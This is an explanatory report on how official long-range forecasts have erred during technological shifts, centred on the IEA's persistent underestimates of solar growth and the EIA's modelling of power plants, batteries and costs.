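# How official long-range forecasts have failed during past technological regime changes

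## What official long-range forecasts are and how their errors are measured

An official long-range forecast is a calculation by a government agency or intergovernmental body of how a quantity will change over the next five to thirty years, such as a country's electricity use, economic growth or number of bookkeepers. Legislatures use these forecasts to set budgets, utilities to plan power stations, and colleges to decide which courses to offer. Nearly all of them rely on some continuity with the past in laws, behavior or the pace of technological improvement, so they are most likely to be wrong when a technology or trend changes course. At such times, some official forecasts have been far too high and others far too low, but some cautious ones have been more accurate than their critics' predictions.

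### The forecasters

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization in Paris, has published the *World Energy Outlook* every year since 1998. The main scenarios in *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) run to 2050. In *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, Evans (2026) ranks the series among the most influential annual accounts of where the world's energy system is heading.

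The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, covers the United States in more detail. By law, its administrator must report each year on energy consumption and supply. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* also runs to 2050, and its readers include federal, state and local governments, industry and trade associations. According to *What we're looking for in the new Annual Energy Outlook*, a commentary by the policy group Climate Leadership Council, investors, regulators and utility planners build the EIA's numbers into their own models. An error in those numbers can therefore carry over into a power company's investment plan.

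Two budget offices do comparable work for public finances. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a nonpartisan agency that serves the US Congress. It uses its economic forecast mainly for its ten-year projections of the federal budget and its analyses of bills (CBO 2025). In its latest winter outlook, it projects that the economy will grow by an average of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036 (CBO 2026). Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which the government set up in 2010, publishes five-year forecasts of the economy and the public finances, along with much longer projections of the public debt. Its forecasts have more direct political consequences than CBO's because they are used to judge whether the chancellor of the exchequer is on course to meet the government's own fiscal rules. A small cut in expected productivity growth can leave a chancellor looking for tax rises.

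The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment ten years ahead, by industry and occupation. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) puts total employment at 176.2 million in 2035, up 3.5 percent from 2025, compared with growth of 10.9 percent over the previous decade. BLS projects only the final year, not the years in between. According to BLS, students, jobseekers and career counselors use the projections, as do state agencies and policymakers when they decide which training to fund.

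### Forecast, projection, scenario and baseline

Several of these bodies say they produce projections rather than forecasts. A forecast in the strict sense is a prediction that its makers expect to come true, within some margin of error. A projection is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions. According to BLS, people use a forecast for its specific values and a projection as a plausible scenario for thinking about long-term trends. The BLS projections assume near full employment, no pandemic or major new war, and no change to existing laws. BLS also warns that its methods reflect gradual structural change and are "not designed for extremely rapid structural change".

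A scenario is one internally consistent path among several, often without an assigned probability. The IEA publishes scenarios and insists that none is a forecast. In the IEA's *Context and scenario design*, all the scenarios start from the same population and economic growth but differ in policy and technology. The Current Policies Scenario includes only measures already in place. The Stated Policies Scenario adds plans that governments have formally put forward, and the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario is designed to meet a climate target.

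The IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) illustrates the first two with Japanese cars. Japan's standards aim for new cars to burn about 4 liters per 100 kilometers in 2030. Under Current Policies, new cars stay at that level afterward, while under Stated Policies they improve to about 3 liters in 2050. The scenarios also differ in an assumption that has little to do with law. The IEA assumes slower progress against technical and practical barriers in Current Policies. New technologies therefore tend to spread less quickly in that scenario than they have in recent years, so it does not simply continue current trends.

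A baseline is the central official projection against which governments compare policies, and it usually holds current law or policy fixed. In the *Annual Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), EIA acknowledges that some readers may find this unsatisfying because policy rarely stays the same, but argues that a fixed reference point is needed to see what a new measure changes. That justifies having a baseline, but not expecting it to come true. EIA's new name for its Reference case, the Counterfactual Baseline, reflects this distinction, and the agency describes it as an experimental control, not the most likely case. It is one of eleven cases in the *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), and most of the others vary an input such as economic growth, energy resources or the cost of zero-carbon technology.

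Forecasting agencies interpret "current law" differently. If a subsidy has an end date, the EIA assumes it will expire then. CBO also includes changes already scheduled in law. For example, the cap on the federal deduction for state and local taxes is $40,000 for 2025 and drops to $10,000 after 2029, and CBO's forecast includes the economic effects of that drop. The IEA's Current Policies Scenario instead assumes that a measure continues past its end date without being strengthened.

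CBO comes closest to forecasting in the strict sense. It aims for the middle of the range of possible outcomes and gives probabilities, such as a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5 and 3.9 percent. But it too must assume that current law will not change. Its early 2009 forecast therefore left out a fiscal stimulus that private forecasters were already assuming, and that Congress passed in February, shortly after the forecast appeared.

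Whether a projection can fairly be scored against what happened is therefore disputed. The agencies can reply that a conditional projection is wrong only if its conditions held and the result did not follow. This defense has some merit. CBO (2026) found that its June 2024 projection of federal revenues for fiscal year 2025 was 6 percent below the actual figure. Without customs duties, which rose with that year's new tariffs, the shortfall was 4 percent, and a current-law projection could not have included those tariffs. But the defense covers only part of a typical error. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) attributes the agency's underestimates of wind and solar power partly to tax credits that Congress kept extending and partly to rapid falls in cost. The current-law rule excuses only the part due to tax credits. People also plan by these numbers, whatever they are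 called, so it seems right to score them and then to ask how much of each error came from assuming that laws would not change.

### Regime changes, recessions and shocks

A regime change, or structural break, is a lasting shift in the average level or growth rate of a quantity. For example, US productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed again about a decade later.

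An economy that grows 2 percent a year from an index of 100 reaches about 122 after ten years. A recession pushes it below that path for a year or two, and faster growth then usually brings it most of the way back. A pandemic or an earthquake may reduce output more, but the old growth rate returns once the shock has passed. If growth instead drops to 1 percent and stays there, output reaches only 110 after ten years and 122 after twenty, when the old path would have led to 149. The gap widens every year, and each new forecast that assumes a return to 2 percent errs in the same direction.

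Evaluators try to separate errors in the long-run view from errors caused by an ill-timed recession. BLS does this by comparing its projections of output and unemployment with "potential" values, which are CBO's estimates of what each would have been if the economy had used its resources fully and sustainably. BLS did not evaluate its 2010–20 projections because the pandemic had distorted the data for the final year.

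However, forecast errors often have a mix of causes. Total US energy use stayed roughly flat from the mid-2000s, while successive EIA outlooks projected an increase. EIA's explanations include slow growth after the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic, new efficiency rules and a long drift toward less energy-intensive activity. The pandemic was a shock, and the drift looks like a regime change. The slow growth could be either, because it began with a recession but lasted a long time. A regime change is also hard to recognize while it is happening. EIA reports that US electricity demand has grown by 2.1 percent a year over the last five years, after 15 nearly flat years, but five years is a short period from which to conclude that the regime has changed.

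### Measuring the error

A forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a negative error is an underestimate. CBO (2023), in a review of its economic forecasts back to 1976, gives a worked example. In January 2017 it expected real GDP, which is output adjusted for inflation, to grow by 2.3 percent in 2017 and 2.0 percent in 2018, an average of 2.2 percent. Actual growth was 2.2 and then 2.9 percent, an average of 2.6. The error is

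2.2 − 2.6 = −0.4 percentage points.

The averages are geometric because growth compounds, so each one is calculated by multiplying the yearly growth factors and taking the root. Part of the forecast error may come from the current-law rule, since private forecasters in early 2017 were probably allowing for a tax cut that CBO could not assume. An error of four-tenths of a point every year for ten years would leave both the economy and tax revenues about 4 percent larger than forecast.

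For a series of *n* errors, e₁ to eₙ, three summary measures are in common use:

- Average error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n
- Average absolute error = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n
- Root mean square error = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

The average error measures bias, the tendency of forecasts to miss in the same direction. The average absolute error ignores direction and measures the typical size of a miss. The root mean square error also ignores direction, but it gives large misses extra weight because it squares each error. Its square equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors, so it combines bias and scatter.

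The average error alone can badly mislead. If a forecaster misses by +3, −1 and −2 points, the average error is zero, even though two of the three forecasts were off by 2 points or more. The table compares this forecaster with a second hypothetical one, whose errors are all in the same direction, and with two series from CBO's record.

| Errors, in percentage points | Average error | Average absolute error | Root mean square error |
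|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: +3, −1, −2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Invented: +1.5, +2, +2.5 | +2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| CBO, real output growth, two-year forecasts | about 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| CBO, ten-year Treasury rate, five-year forecasts | +0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The interest-rate row shows systematic bias. The average error was 0.9 and the average absolute error was 1.0, so overestimates made up nearly all of the total error. Interest rates trended downward for decades, and forecasters did not anticipate it. The average error for growth is zero because two long periods of bias in opposite directions cancel out. CBO tended to underpredict growth in the 1980s and 1990s and has tended to overpredict it since 2000.

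CBO also uses past errors to put a range around new forecasts. If the errors average close to zero and roughly follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of outcomes should fall within one root mean square error of the forecast. In 2023 that gave a range of 0.6 to 3.1 percent around a central forecast of 1.9 percent growth a year over five years. When the average error reaches 0.3 of the root mean square error, CBO instead uses the "two-thirds spread", which is the distance between the highest and lowest errors after dropping the top sixth and the bottom sixth. For the Treasury-rate forecasts, the ratio is about 0.75, far over that threshold. Their spread is 1.2 points, which would put the range at 0.6 either side of the forecast. That range is right only if the old bias has gone. If errors kept averaging +0.9, most outcomes would fall below it. Any range built this way assumes that future surprises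 will be about as large as past ones, and that assumption is least safe during a regime change.

Percentage-point errors suit growth rates, but percentage errors work better for dollars or jobs, because a $5 billion miss meant more in 1992 than in 2014. BLS therefore uses the mean absolute percent error, which averages the size of the misses as a percentage of the actual outcome. It also has a weighted version in which small groups count for less.

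### Naive models and famous failures

Some quantities are harder to predict than others, so forecasts are usually judged against a naive model, a simple rule that takes no expertise and that a serious forecast should beat. An error of 5 percent would be poor for the number of schoolteachers but remarkably small for the output of an industry that barely existed ten years earlier. BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* describes four naive models. For the whole economy, BLS takes the average growth of potential output over the previous ten years and carries it forward. For the labor force and for industries, it extends a straight line drawn through the previous ten years of data. For occupations, it assumes that each one keeps its existing share of total employment. BLS aims to beat these rules on a majority of variables. The result can be expressed simply by dividing the forecast's root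 mean square error by the naive model's. A ratio below 1 means the forecast did better, though a ratio of 0.97 would suggest that a great deal of modeling had improved accuracy very little.

The Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts, had an average error of +1.0 points on five-year forecasts of the ten-year Treasury rate, slightly worse than CBO's. CBO treats such shared misses as a sign that everyone lacked the same information, but they could equally come from forecasters thinking alike. The forecasts of successive presidential administrations had a smaller average error, +0.5 points, but their typical miss, 1.1 points, was no smaller.

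These comparisons require a forecaster's whole record, but critics of official forecasts usually start from a single large failure. The best-known example is probably the IEA's solar projections, which showed yearly installations staying roughly flat while actual installations rose rapidly. Any forecaster who makes enough forecasts will get some badly wrong. Even if CBO's two-thirds ranges are exactly right, outcomes should fall outside them a third of the time. Among forty independent errors that follow a bell curve around zero, the largest will typically be more than twice the root mean square error. CBO forecasts hundreds of variables, so critics can always find large errors to cite.

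Studying regime changes makes selection bias worse, because people identify the breaks afterward. Suppose growth is 2 percent in each of four decades and 3 percent in the fifth. A forecaster who always predicts 2 percent has errors of 0, 0, 0, 0 and −1 percentage points. A critic who always predicts 3 percent has errors of +1 in the first four decades and 0 in the fifth. Anyone who looks only at the fifth decade will conclude that the critic understood the economy, even though the critic was wrong in the other four. A fair test of a method for catching breaks therefore counts its false alarms as well as its successes.

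The EIA's retrospective is useful because it compares projections from many editions of the outlook with the outcomes, rather than selecting only the worst misses. Its dataset goes back to 2005. Wind, solar, oil and natural gas production all grew faster than the agency projected, while coal and total energy use came in lower. Nuclear generation and electricity prices, which are rarely mentioned, stayed fairly close to the projections.

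## The International Energy Agency's solar projections

Researchers outside the IEA have compared successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* with what happened, much as the EIA does with its own projections. They found that the IEA underestimated solar power in edition after edition, in its ambitious scenarios as well as its central one. The reasons for these underestimates are less certain. In 2026 the solar market is on course to shrink, as the agency had warned it could.

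Solar power here means photovoltaic panels, which turn light directly into electricity. Their capacity, measured in gigawatts (GW), is the most they can produce in full sun. Most of the argument concerns annual additions, the capacity the world installs in one year.

### From assumptions to annual additions

The IEA has produced long-term projections since 1993, first with its World Energy Model and now with a successor that combines it with a second model. According to the IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model Documentation* (2025), the current version simulates energy supply and use in 29 regions. Assumptions about population, economic growth, policy and technology costs determine how much electricity each region will need. The model then retires old power stations and adds new ones to meet the remaining demand.

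In the IEA's *World Energy Model Documentation* (2018), the choice among new plants starts from their levelized cost. This is the average cost of a unit of electricity over a plant's lifetime, including construction, financing, maintenance and fuel. That year the IEA began to adjust the cost for the value of what each plant supplies:

Value-adjusted cost = levelized cost + (Ē − E) + (C̄ − C) + (F̄ − F)

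E is the average price of electricity in the hours when the plant runs, C is the value of its contribution at peak demand, and F is the value of its flexibility. The letters with bars are averages for the whole power system. Suppose solar power costs $40 per megawatt-hour, but compared with the system average, its midday electricity is worth $8 less, its contribution at peak demand $6 less, and its flexibility $2 less. Its adjusted cost is 40 + 8 + 6 + 2 = $56. A coal plant that costs $55 and is average in all three respects would rank as cheaper on this measure, although its electricity costs $15 more to produce.

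A plant's capacity credit is the share of its capacity that a grid operator can count on when demand is highest. If demand peaks at 100 GW in the early evening, 20 GW of panels might reduce the peak left for other plants by only 2 GW. The panels' capacity credit is then 2 / 20, or 10 percent, and the region still needs nearly as many other power stations as before.

The policy assumptions in the IEA's projections depend mainly on the scenario. For years the central one was the New Policies Scenario. Evans (2019), in *‘Profound shifts’ underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook*, reported that the IEA had renamed it the Stated Policies Scenario. This scenario assumes that governments will extend time-limited policies at a similar pace, but not that they will meet every target. In 2025 the IEA also brought back the narrower Current Policies Scenario.

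Both are exploratory scenarios, in which the IEA sets the starting conditions and calculates where they lead. Normative scenarios work backward from a goal. The best known is Net Zero Emissions by 2050, which the IEA first published in 2021. Before that, its main climate pathway was the Sustainable Development Scenario.

### Projections and outcomes

The most famous comparison is a chart by Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017), Hoekstra used outlooks from 13 of the previous 16 years. A thick black line showing actual annual installations climbs steeply, while the thin lines that branch off it, one for each edition's projection, are nearly horizontal. Hoekstra said that every edition since 2002 had "assumed the sector would hardly grow or even contract".

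Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the same pattern. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest data but left the trend after that point almost unchanged. Plotted together, the projections form a series of flat lines, each starting higher than the last.

The table shows the size of the errors in three editions. DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018) gives the figures for the 2010 outlook, ScienceAlert gives the projection current in early 2016, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* gives the 2018 figure, which is from the New Policies Scenario. The outcomes are the IEA's own counts of additions and DW's figure for total capacity.

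| Projection | Projected | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 outlook: total capacity at the end of 2017 | about 85 GW | 402 GW | −79% |
| 2010 outlook: annual additions | under 10 GW | 97 GW in 2017 | about −90% |
| Early 2016: annual additions | about 50 GW | 97 GW in 2017 | about −48% |
| 2018 outlook: annual additions, declining to 90 GW by 2035 | 90 to 100 GW | 605 GW in 2025 | about −84% |

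These are very large errors over periods of seven years or less, and the 2016 projection was off by nearly half within two years. The errors are all in the same direction, a clear case of systematic bias. The naive model assumes that next year's additions will equal this year's. The IEA's central projections were close to that, and in 2018 slightly worse, because they showed a decline.

Growth rates can make the projections look better than they were. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) found that the IEA had predicted growth in total solar capacity of 16 to 32 percent a year between 1998 and 2010, when the actual average was 38 percent. A forecast of double-digit growth in total capacity can still assume flat annual additions. For example, a fleet of 100 GW that gains 25 GW every year grows by 25 percent in the first year and 10 percent in the seventh. Differences in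 the growth rate also compound. At 19 percent a year, capacity is 5.7 times as large after a decade, and at 38 percent it is 25 times as large.

For solar itself, the IEA's error was to repeatedly project a break in the trend, rather than to miss a regime change. Annual additions had been growing fast for years and continued to do so, but each new outlook in effect projected that this growth would almost stop.

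The most thorough check, which covers far more than solar, is a paper in *Renewable and Sustainable Energy Reviews* by Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland. It compares the IEA's outlooks published from 1993 to 2022 with the outcomes. In their summary for pv magazine, they report that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but that it underestimated solar growth throughout. Their own research favors a fully renewable energy system with about four times as much solar capacity in 2050 as the IEA's 2022 Net Zero scenario, so they have a position in this debate, but their data agree with Hoekstra's.

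In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke (2025) examined the same data and also concluded that the exploratory scenarios matched total energy demand well. World demand rose almost in a straight line, interrupted only by the financial crisis and the pandemic, which made it much easier to project. An accurate total can also hide large errors in its parts. Solar supplied only a little over 8 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), so even an 80 percent error in solar capacity had little effect on the projected total.

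The IEA's projections for some other energy sources were too high. Its 2006 to 2008 outlooks projected a massive increase in coal power, but Pielke notes that the IEA had substantially reduced that projection by 2010. The 2010 outlook projected 470 GW of nuclear capacity by the end of 2017, about a third more than the 353 GW that DW reports for that date.

### Why the projections stayed flat

Critics have proposed four main explanations: policy, cost, built-in limits on growth, and institutional bias. The IEA's own descriptions of its methods support only some of them.

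Policy assumptions are the best-documented explanation for the IEA's low solar projections. The flat lines in Hoekstra's chart come from the New Policies Scenario, in which the IEA assumed that governments would renew policies as they expired but mostly left out the possibility that they would keep making them more ambitious. The common claim that the IEA assumed solar subsidies would lapse is therefore wrong for these projections, though Koomey confirms it for the Current Policies Scenario in the 2017 and 2018 editions. China set a 2020 solar target of 1.8 GW in 2008 and had raised it to 105 GW by the end of 2016. A projection based on the targets in force at the time would have been far too low even if China had met each one exactly.

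Those figures come from the IEA's 2019 commentary *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, which also calls policy the key driver of deployment. Koomey inferred much the same from the scenarios. In the 2017 edition, annual installations in 2040 were almost twice as high under New Policies as under Current Policies, and roughly doubled again under Sustainable Development. He found this odd because costs would have kept falling even if the world had installed only 100 GW a year, and cheaper panels should attract more buyers without new policy.

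The evidence on cost is mixed. Creutzig argues that energy models generally paid too little attention to how quickly panels became cheaper as production grew, and were too optimistic about the costs of competing technologies. This criticism is of energy models as a group, not the IEA's specifically. The IEA says it uses learning curves to project the costs of many new technologies, but those curves may still underestimate how quickly costs fall.

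In 2018 the IEA assumed that investors in power plants needed a return of 8 percent a year in rich countries and 7 percent elsewhere. The IEA's more recent assumptions, which draw on surveys and market data, put the figure for large solar plants at 4 to 7 percent. The required return affects the cost of solar power more than that of gas or coal, because a solar plant has no fuel bill and nearly all of its cost comes at the start. Over 25 years, reducing the return from 8 to 5 percent cuts the annual payment on the same investment by about a quarter. Some of the change may reflect a real fall in financing costs, so the old figure was not necessarily wrong by that much when the IEA used it.

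Cost errors cannot fully explain the flat projections. By 2019 the IEA knew that solar costs had fallen by about two-thirds in five years, and it expected them to fall further, but it still projected flat additions. It argued that solar panels lose value as they become common because they all produce power at the same time of day. In India, for example, it projected that solar would have a lower levelized cost than coal by 2025 but would become less competitive after 2030, once it supplied more than a tenth of the country's electricity. This argument is reasonable for the 2030s, but it does little to explain flat projections for years when solar's share was tiny. It also cannot have caused the errors in earlier editions, because the IEA introduced the value adjustment only in 2018.

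Koomey suspected, from the shape of the IEA's results, that its model contained arbitrary caps on wind and solar power. He and his colleagues had already found three levels of such caps on wind in the EIA's model as it stood in 1999. The IEA's 2025 documentation confirms that limits of some kind exist, explaining that the model departs from the cheapest path to allow for "feasible ramp-up rates", shortages of capital and public acceptance. But that does not establish how tight the limits were in 2010, or whether they caused the low solar projections. Outsiders have had trouble answering such questions. Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion* says that, even after reading the documentation, it was unclear how the IEA's hour-by-hour simulations affected its choice of new plants.

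The most serious accusation is that the IEA favors established industries. Sven Teske, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, reviewed the outlooks from 2000 to 2020. The university's summary of the review, *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review*, describes signs of a consistent bias toward futures with little disruption to the fossil fuel industry. Teske also told DW he had heard unofficially that the amount of nuclear power in the scenarios was "basically dictated".

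Overestimating nuclear and coal while underestimating solar fits this account, but it also fits simpler ones. The 2018 documentation ties new nuclear plants to government policy, and governments often announce more reactors than they build. Creutzig found that Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, also underestimated solar. Its most optimistic scenarios, from 2007 to 2010, projected that growth would slow to between 24 and 32 percent a year, but actual growth was faster. Loyalty to the coal industry cannot explain that error. An institutional bias may have made the IEA's errors worse, but the published evidence for it is thin.

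### "Scenarios, not forecasts"

The IEA usually replies that its critics misunderstand the purpose of the *Outlook*. It told DW in 2018 that the report deals with "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions", based on actual government policies. On this view, the projections fell short because governments did more than they had planned.

Unexpectedly strong policy does not fully explain the gap, because solar also grew faster than in the IEA scenarios that assumed much stronger policy. The IEA's 2019 commentary on its Sustainable Development scenario had the leading solar markets (China, India, Japan, the United States and the European Union) installing a combined 120 GW or so a year up to 2030. China alone installed about 300 GW in 2025, according to S&P Global figures in Saur Energy's *Global solar additions set for first decline in 2026*. In the 2022 Net Zero scenario, annual additions peaked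 at 657 GW in 2040. The world came close to that peak in 2025 without adopting anything like net-zero policies. Pielke also found that actual additions far exceeded those in the normative scenarios.

The IEA can partly defend the low solar figures in its normative scenarios. Each scenario is one route to a goal, and the agency deliberately spreads its routes over many technologies in case one disappoints. A scenario can therefore show less solar than the world will install without being wrong about the goal. Pielke also points out that the scenarios needed fewer new power plants because energy demand in them levels off from about 2020, whereas actual demand kept rising. But the scenarios were meant to cut emissions as practically as possible, and solar turned out to be one of the cheapest ways to do that. The IEA most likely included so little solar because it did not think the technology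 could grow so fast.

The IEA's 2019 commentary supports that reading. The agency calculated that if annual solar additions kept growing by 27 percent a year, as they had over the previous five years, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030. It thought this implausible because it would far exceed governments' goals and any rate of construction in history. It also pointed to onshore wind, where annual additions fell from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017 even though costs kept falling. Growth of 27 percent a year from 97 GW in 2017 gives 656 GW in 2025. Actual additions that year were 605 GW, so up to that point the path the IEA dismissed was far more accurate than the one it published.

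The defense does not cover the IEA's separate five-year outlook for renewable energy, which the agency pointed to in its reply to DW and does call a forecast. The outlook's forecasts were also much too low, at least for a time.

### The upward revisions and what followed

In May 2021 the IEA raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25 percent, only six months after its previous one, as Evans (2021), in *‘Exceptional new normal’*, reported. Larger changes followed. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, tracked what the agency expected the world to build in the same five years, 2022 to 2026, across all types of renewable power:

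- In the 2020 report, 1,092 GW.
- In the 2021 report, 1,496 GW.
- In the 2022 report, about 1,920 GW.

The IEA attributed the last increase to high fossil fuel prices and to the policies that governments adopted after Russia invaded Ukraine, which it could hardly have foreseen in 2020. But the forecast had already risen by 37 percent between the 2020 and 2021 reports, before the invasion. The world added 800 GW of renewable capacity in 2025, 16 percent more than in 2024. The total for the two years, about 1,490 GW, matched what the 2021 report had forecast for five years.

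The *Outlook* also changed, and in its 2024 edition solar generation quadruples by 2030 and solar becomes the world's largest source of electricity by 2033, according to *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024). The IEA then revised downward, cutting its overall forecast by 5 percent in its 2025 renewables report, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030*. The largest cut was to the forecast for the United States, where the government was phasing out tax credits. The IEA lowered its US solar forecast by almost 40 percent, or about 140 GW by 2030.

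*World Energy Outlook 2025* again projects nearly flat annual solar additions, though at a much higher level than earlier editions did. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that additions average about 540 GW a year up to 2035 under Current Policies and about 650 GW under Stated Policies. The lower figure is 11 percent below what the world installed in 2025, and the higher one is 7 percent above it.

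The agency's newest forecast is similar. In the IEA's *Renewables 2026* (2026), the world adds 3,600 GW of solar from 2026 to 2031, about three-quarters of all new renewable capacity (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That averages 600 GW a year over the six years, almost exactly the 2025 level. *World Energy Outlook 2026* followed on 19 November 2026 and is too recent to compare with outcomes.

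### The fall in 2026

A flat projection looks more defensible now than it did in 2018, because the market has stopped growing for the moment. pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW* reports that SolarPower Europe, the industry's European trade association, counted 664 GW of new solar in 2025 and expects 612 GW in 2026, a fall of 8 percent. The association calls this the first contraction in more than two decades. The research firm GlobalData also expects a decline, but calls it the first since 2018, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026). SolarPower Europe's count for 2025 is about a tenth higher than the IEA's. If the same gap holds in 2026, its forecast is equivalent to about 560 GW on the IEA's count.

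The IEA's 2025 renewables report forecast almost 600 GW of new solar for that year and a little over 500 GW for 2026. The 2025 figure was very close to the 605 GW the agency later counted, although the year was well advanced when it made the forecast. The agency also seems right that additions will fall in 2026, but its figure for that year may again prove somewhat low.

The cause of the decline also supports the agency's long-standing view that solar depends heavily on government decisions. In mid-2025 China replaced guaranteed prices for solar power with competitive bidding. Developers rushed to finish projects before the change, and installations then dropped sharply. S&P Global expects China's additions to fall from about 300 GW in 2025 to about 200 GW in 2026, a steeper drop than the 24 percent SolarPower Europe forecasts. GlobalData also cites policy changes in the United States and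 Pakistan, and expects growth to resume in 2027.

Even after the fall, the world will install about six times as much solar in 2026 as the IEA's central scenario projected in 2018. But simple extrapolation now gives too high a figure. Growth of 27 percent a year from 2017 would bring additions to about 834 GW in 2026, at least a third more than the forecasts for the year. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030. Additions would have to grow by about 13 percent a year from SolarPower Europe's figure for 2026 to reach that level by 2030. Solar has grown faster than that for most of its history, but in *Renewables 2026* the IEA forecasts hardly any growth above the 2025 level.

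## Batteries, electric cars and the US energy agency's record

The EIA publishes its model in enough detail to show why a projection comes out flat, and it compares its past projections with the outcomes for each year. Up to 2015, its solar record looks much like the IEA's. But its largest errors in electricity were in coal and natural gas, because it also failed to foresee the shale gas boom.

### How the model picks power plants and cars

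The EIA produces its *Annual Energy Outlook* with the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS), a set of linked modules for fuel supply, power generation and each group of energy users. EIA's *Electricity Market Module* (2025) describes the power generation module. For each future year, this module takes electricity demand, fuel prices and economic conditions from the rest of the system and estimates what electricity producers will do. It calculates the cheapest way to supply each of 25 regions within environmental and operating limits.

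In the EIA's model, the choice between plants depends largely on how each plant's levelized cost compares with its levelized avoided cost, the EIA's term for the revenue available to the plant over the same period. Suppose the model's inputs give a solar farm a levelized cost of $40 per megawatt-hour and revenue of $36. The projection will tend to leave the farm out. If the real cost has already fallen to $32, developers will build it anyway, and the projection will be wrong even if every other input is right. A modest error in assumed cost can therefore cause a large error in projected construction.

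The same calculation includes current law, because a tax credit reduces the revenue a plant needs while the credit lasts. The EIA also judges legal risks. In the 2026 edition, it adds three percentage points to the financing cost of wind, solar and battery projects while their tax credits last, because new rules on foreign components make it uncertain which projects will qualify. It adds the same three points for the most efficient type of new gas plant, because future climate policy could make such a plant unprofitable sooner.

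In the EIA's car projections, buyers shift toward more efficient vehicles as technology costs fall, but the results also depend on emission standards and on the agency's assumptions about manufacturers' product plans and charging stations.

### Where a falling cost enters late

According to the EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), most of the starting costs in its projections come from an engineering consultant's January 2024 report, which the agency adjusts for metal prices and for capacity built since 2023. For the 2026 edition, the agency mainly reviewed the costs of gas-fired plants, which shortages had raised by 20 to 40 percent. It kept a starting cost for grid batteries derived from the 2024 report. For a four-hour battery, that cost is $1,521 per kilowatt, or about $380 per kilowatt-hour of storage. If battery prices have fallen faster since 2023 than the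 adjustments allow, the projected cost starts too high.

The model then lowers costs as the world builds more:

Cost = a × C^(−b), where 2^(−b) = 1 − learning rate

C is cumulative capacity, a sets the starting level, and the learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time C doubles. The EIA reduces this rate in steps. For batteries and solar modules, it is 20 percent for the first doubling, 10 percent for each of the next five, and 1 percent after that. A component that starts at $100 would cost $80 after one doubling and about $47 after six, compared with about $26 after six at a steady 20 percent. Onshore wind is already at the 1 percent stage. The EIA reasons that untested designs improve quickly and conventional ones slowly. This is sensible in general, but it requires someone to judge in advance when a technology has matured.

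Foreign solar, wind and battery construction also counts toward the doublings that lower costs in the EIA's model, but the EIA takes future foreign additions from its 2023 international outlook. If that outlook was too low, the doublings come late, costs stay high, and the model projects less construction in the United States as well. Electric car batteries count toward the cost reductions for grid batteries, so a low projection of electric car sales also makes grid storage look more expensive.

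The EIA does guard against the opposite mistake. Developers tend to underestimate what the first plant of a new design will cost, so the agency adds a markup for unproven technologies, such as 10 percent for small nuclear reactors.

### Solar projections before and after 2016

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) lists what each edition projected for 2021. The table gives generation in billions of kilowatt-hours and net gas imports in trillions of cubic feet, with a minus sign for net exports.

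| Edition | Solar | Wind | Gas-fired | Coal-fired | Net gas imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3.5 | 51 | 1,053 | 2,554 | 5.21 |
| 2010 | 19 | 199 | 762 | 2,117 | 2.58 |
| 2013 | 38 | 166 | 1,189 | 1,663 | −0.42 |
| 2015 | 52 | 232 | 1,116 | 1,714 | −2.95 |
| 2016 | 115 | 434 | 1,164 | 1,347 | −3.56 |
| 2018 | 159 | 384 | 1,379 | 1,158 | −3.83 |
| 2020 | 181 | 370 | 1,639 | 852 | −3.80 |
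| Actual | 164 | 380 | 1,575 | 899 | −3.85 |

Later editions had fewer years to forecast, so it is fairer to compare all editions over the same number of years. The five-year projections of solar generation were 61 to 82 percent too low in every edition from 2007 to 2015, and 30 percent too low in the 2016 edition.

In *Looking the wrong way*, Gilbert and Sovacool (2016) examined twelve years of the outlook's projections for six types of renewable power. They found that the EIA had consistently underprojected most types over the medium and long term, and blamed inaccuracies, limitations and inconsistencies in the model. The EIA has put more weight on policy. It found that assuming lower costs raised the renewable share in its projections, but that policy remained a dominant influence over the following decade.

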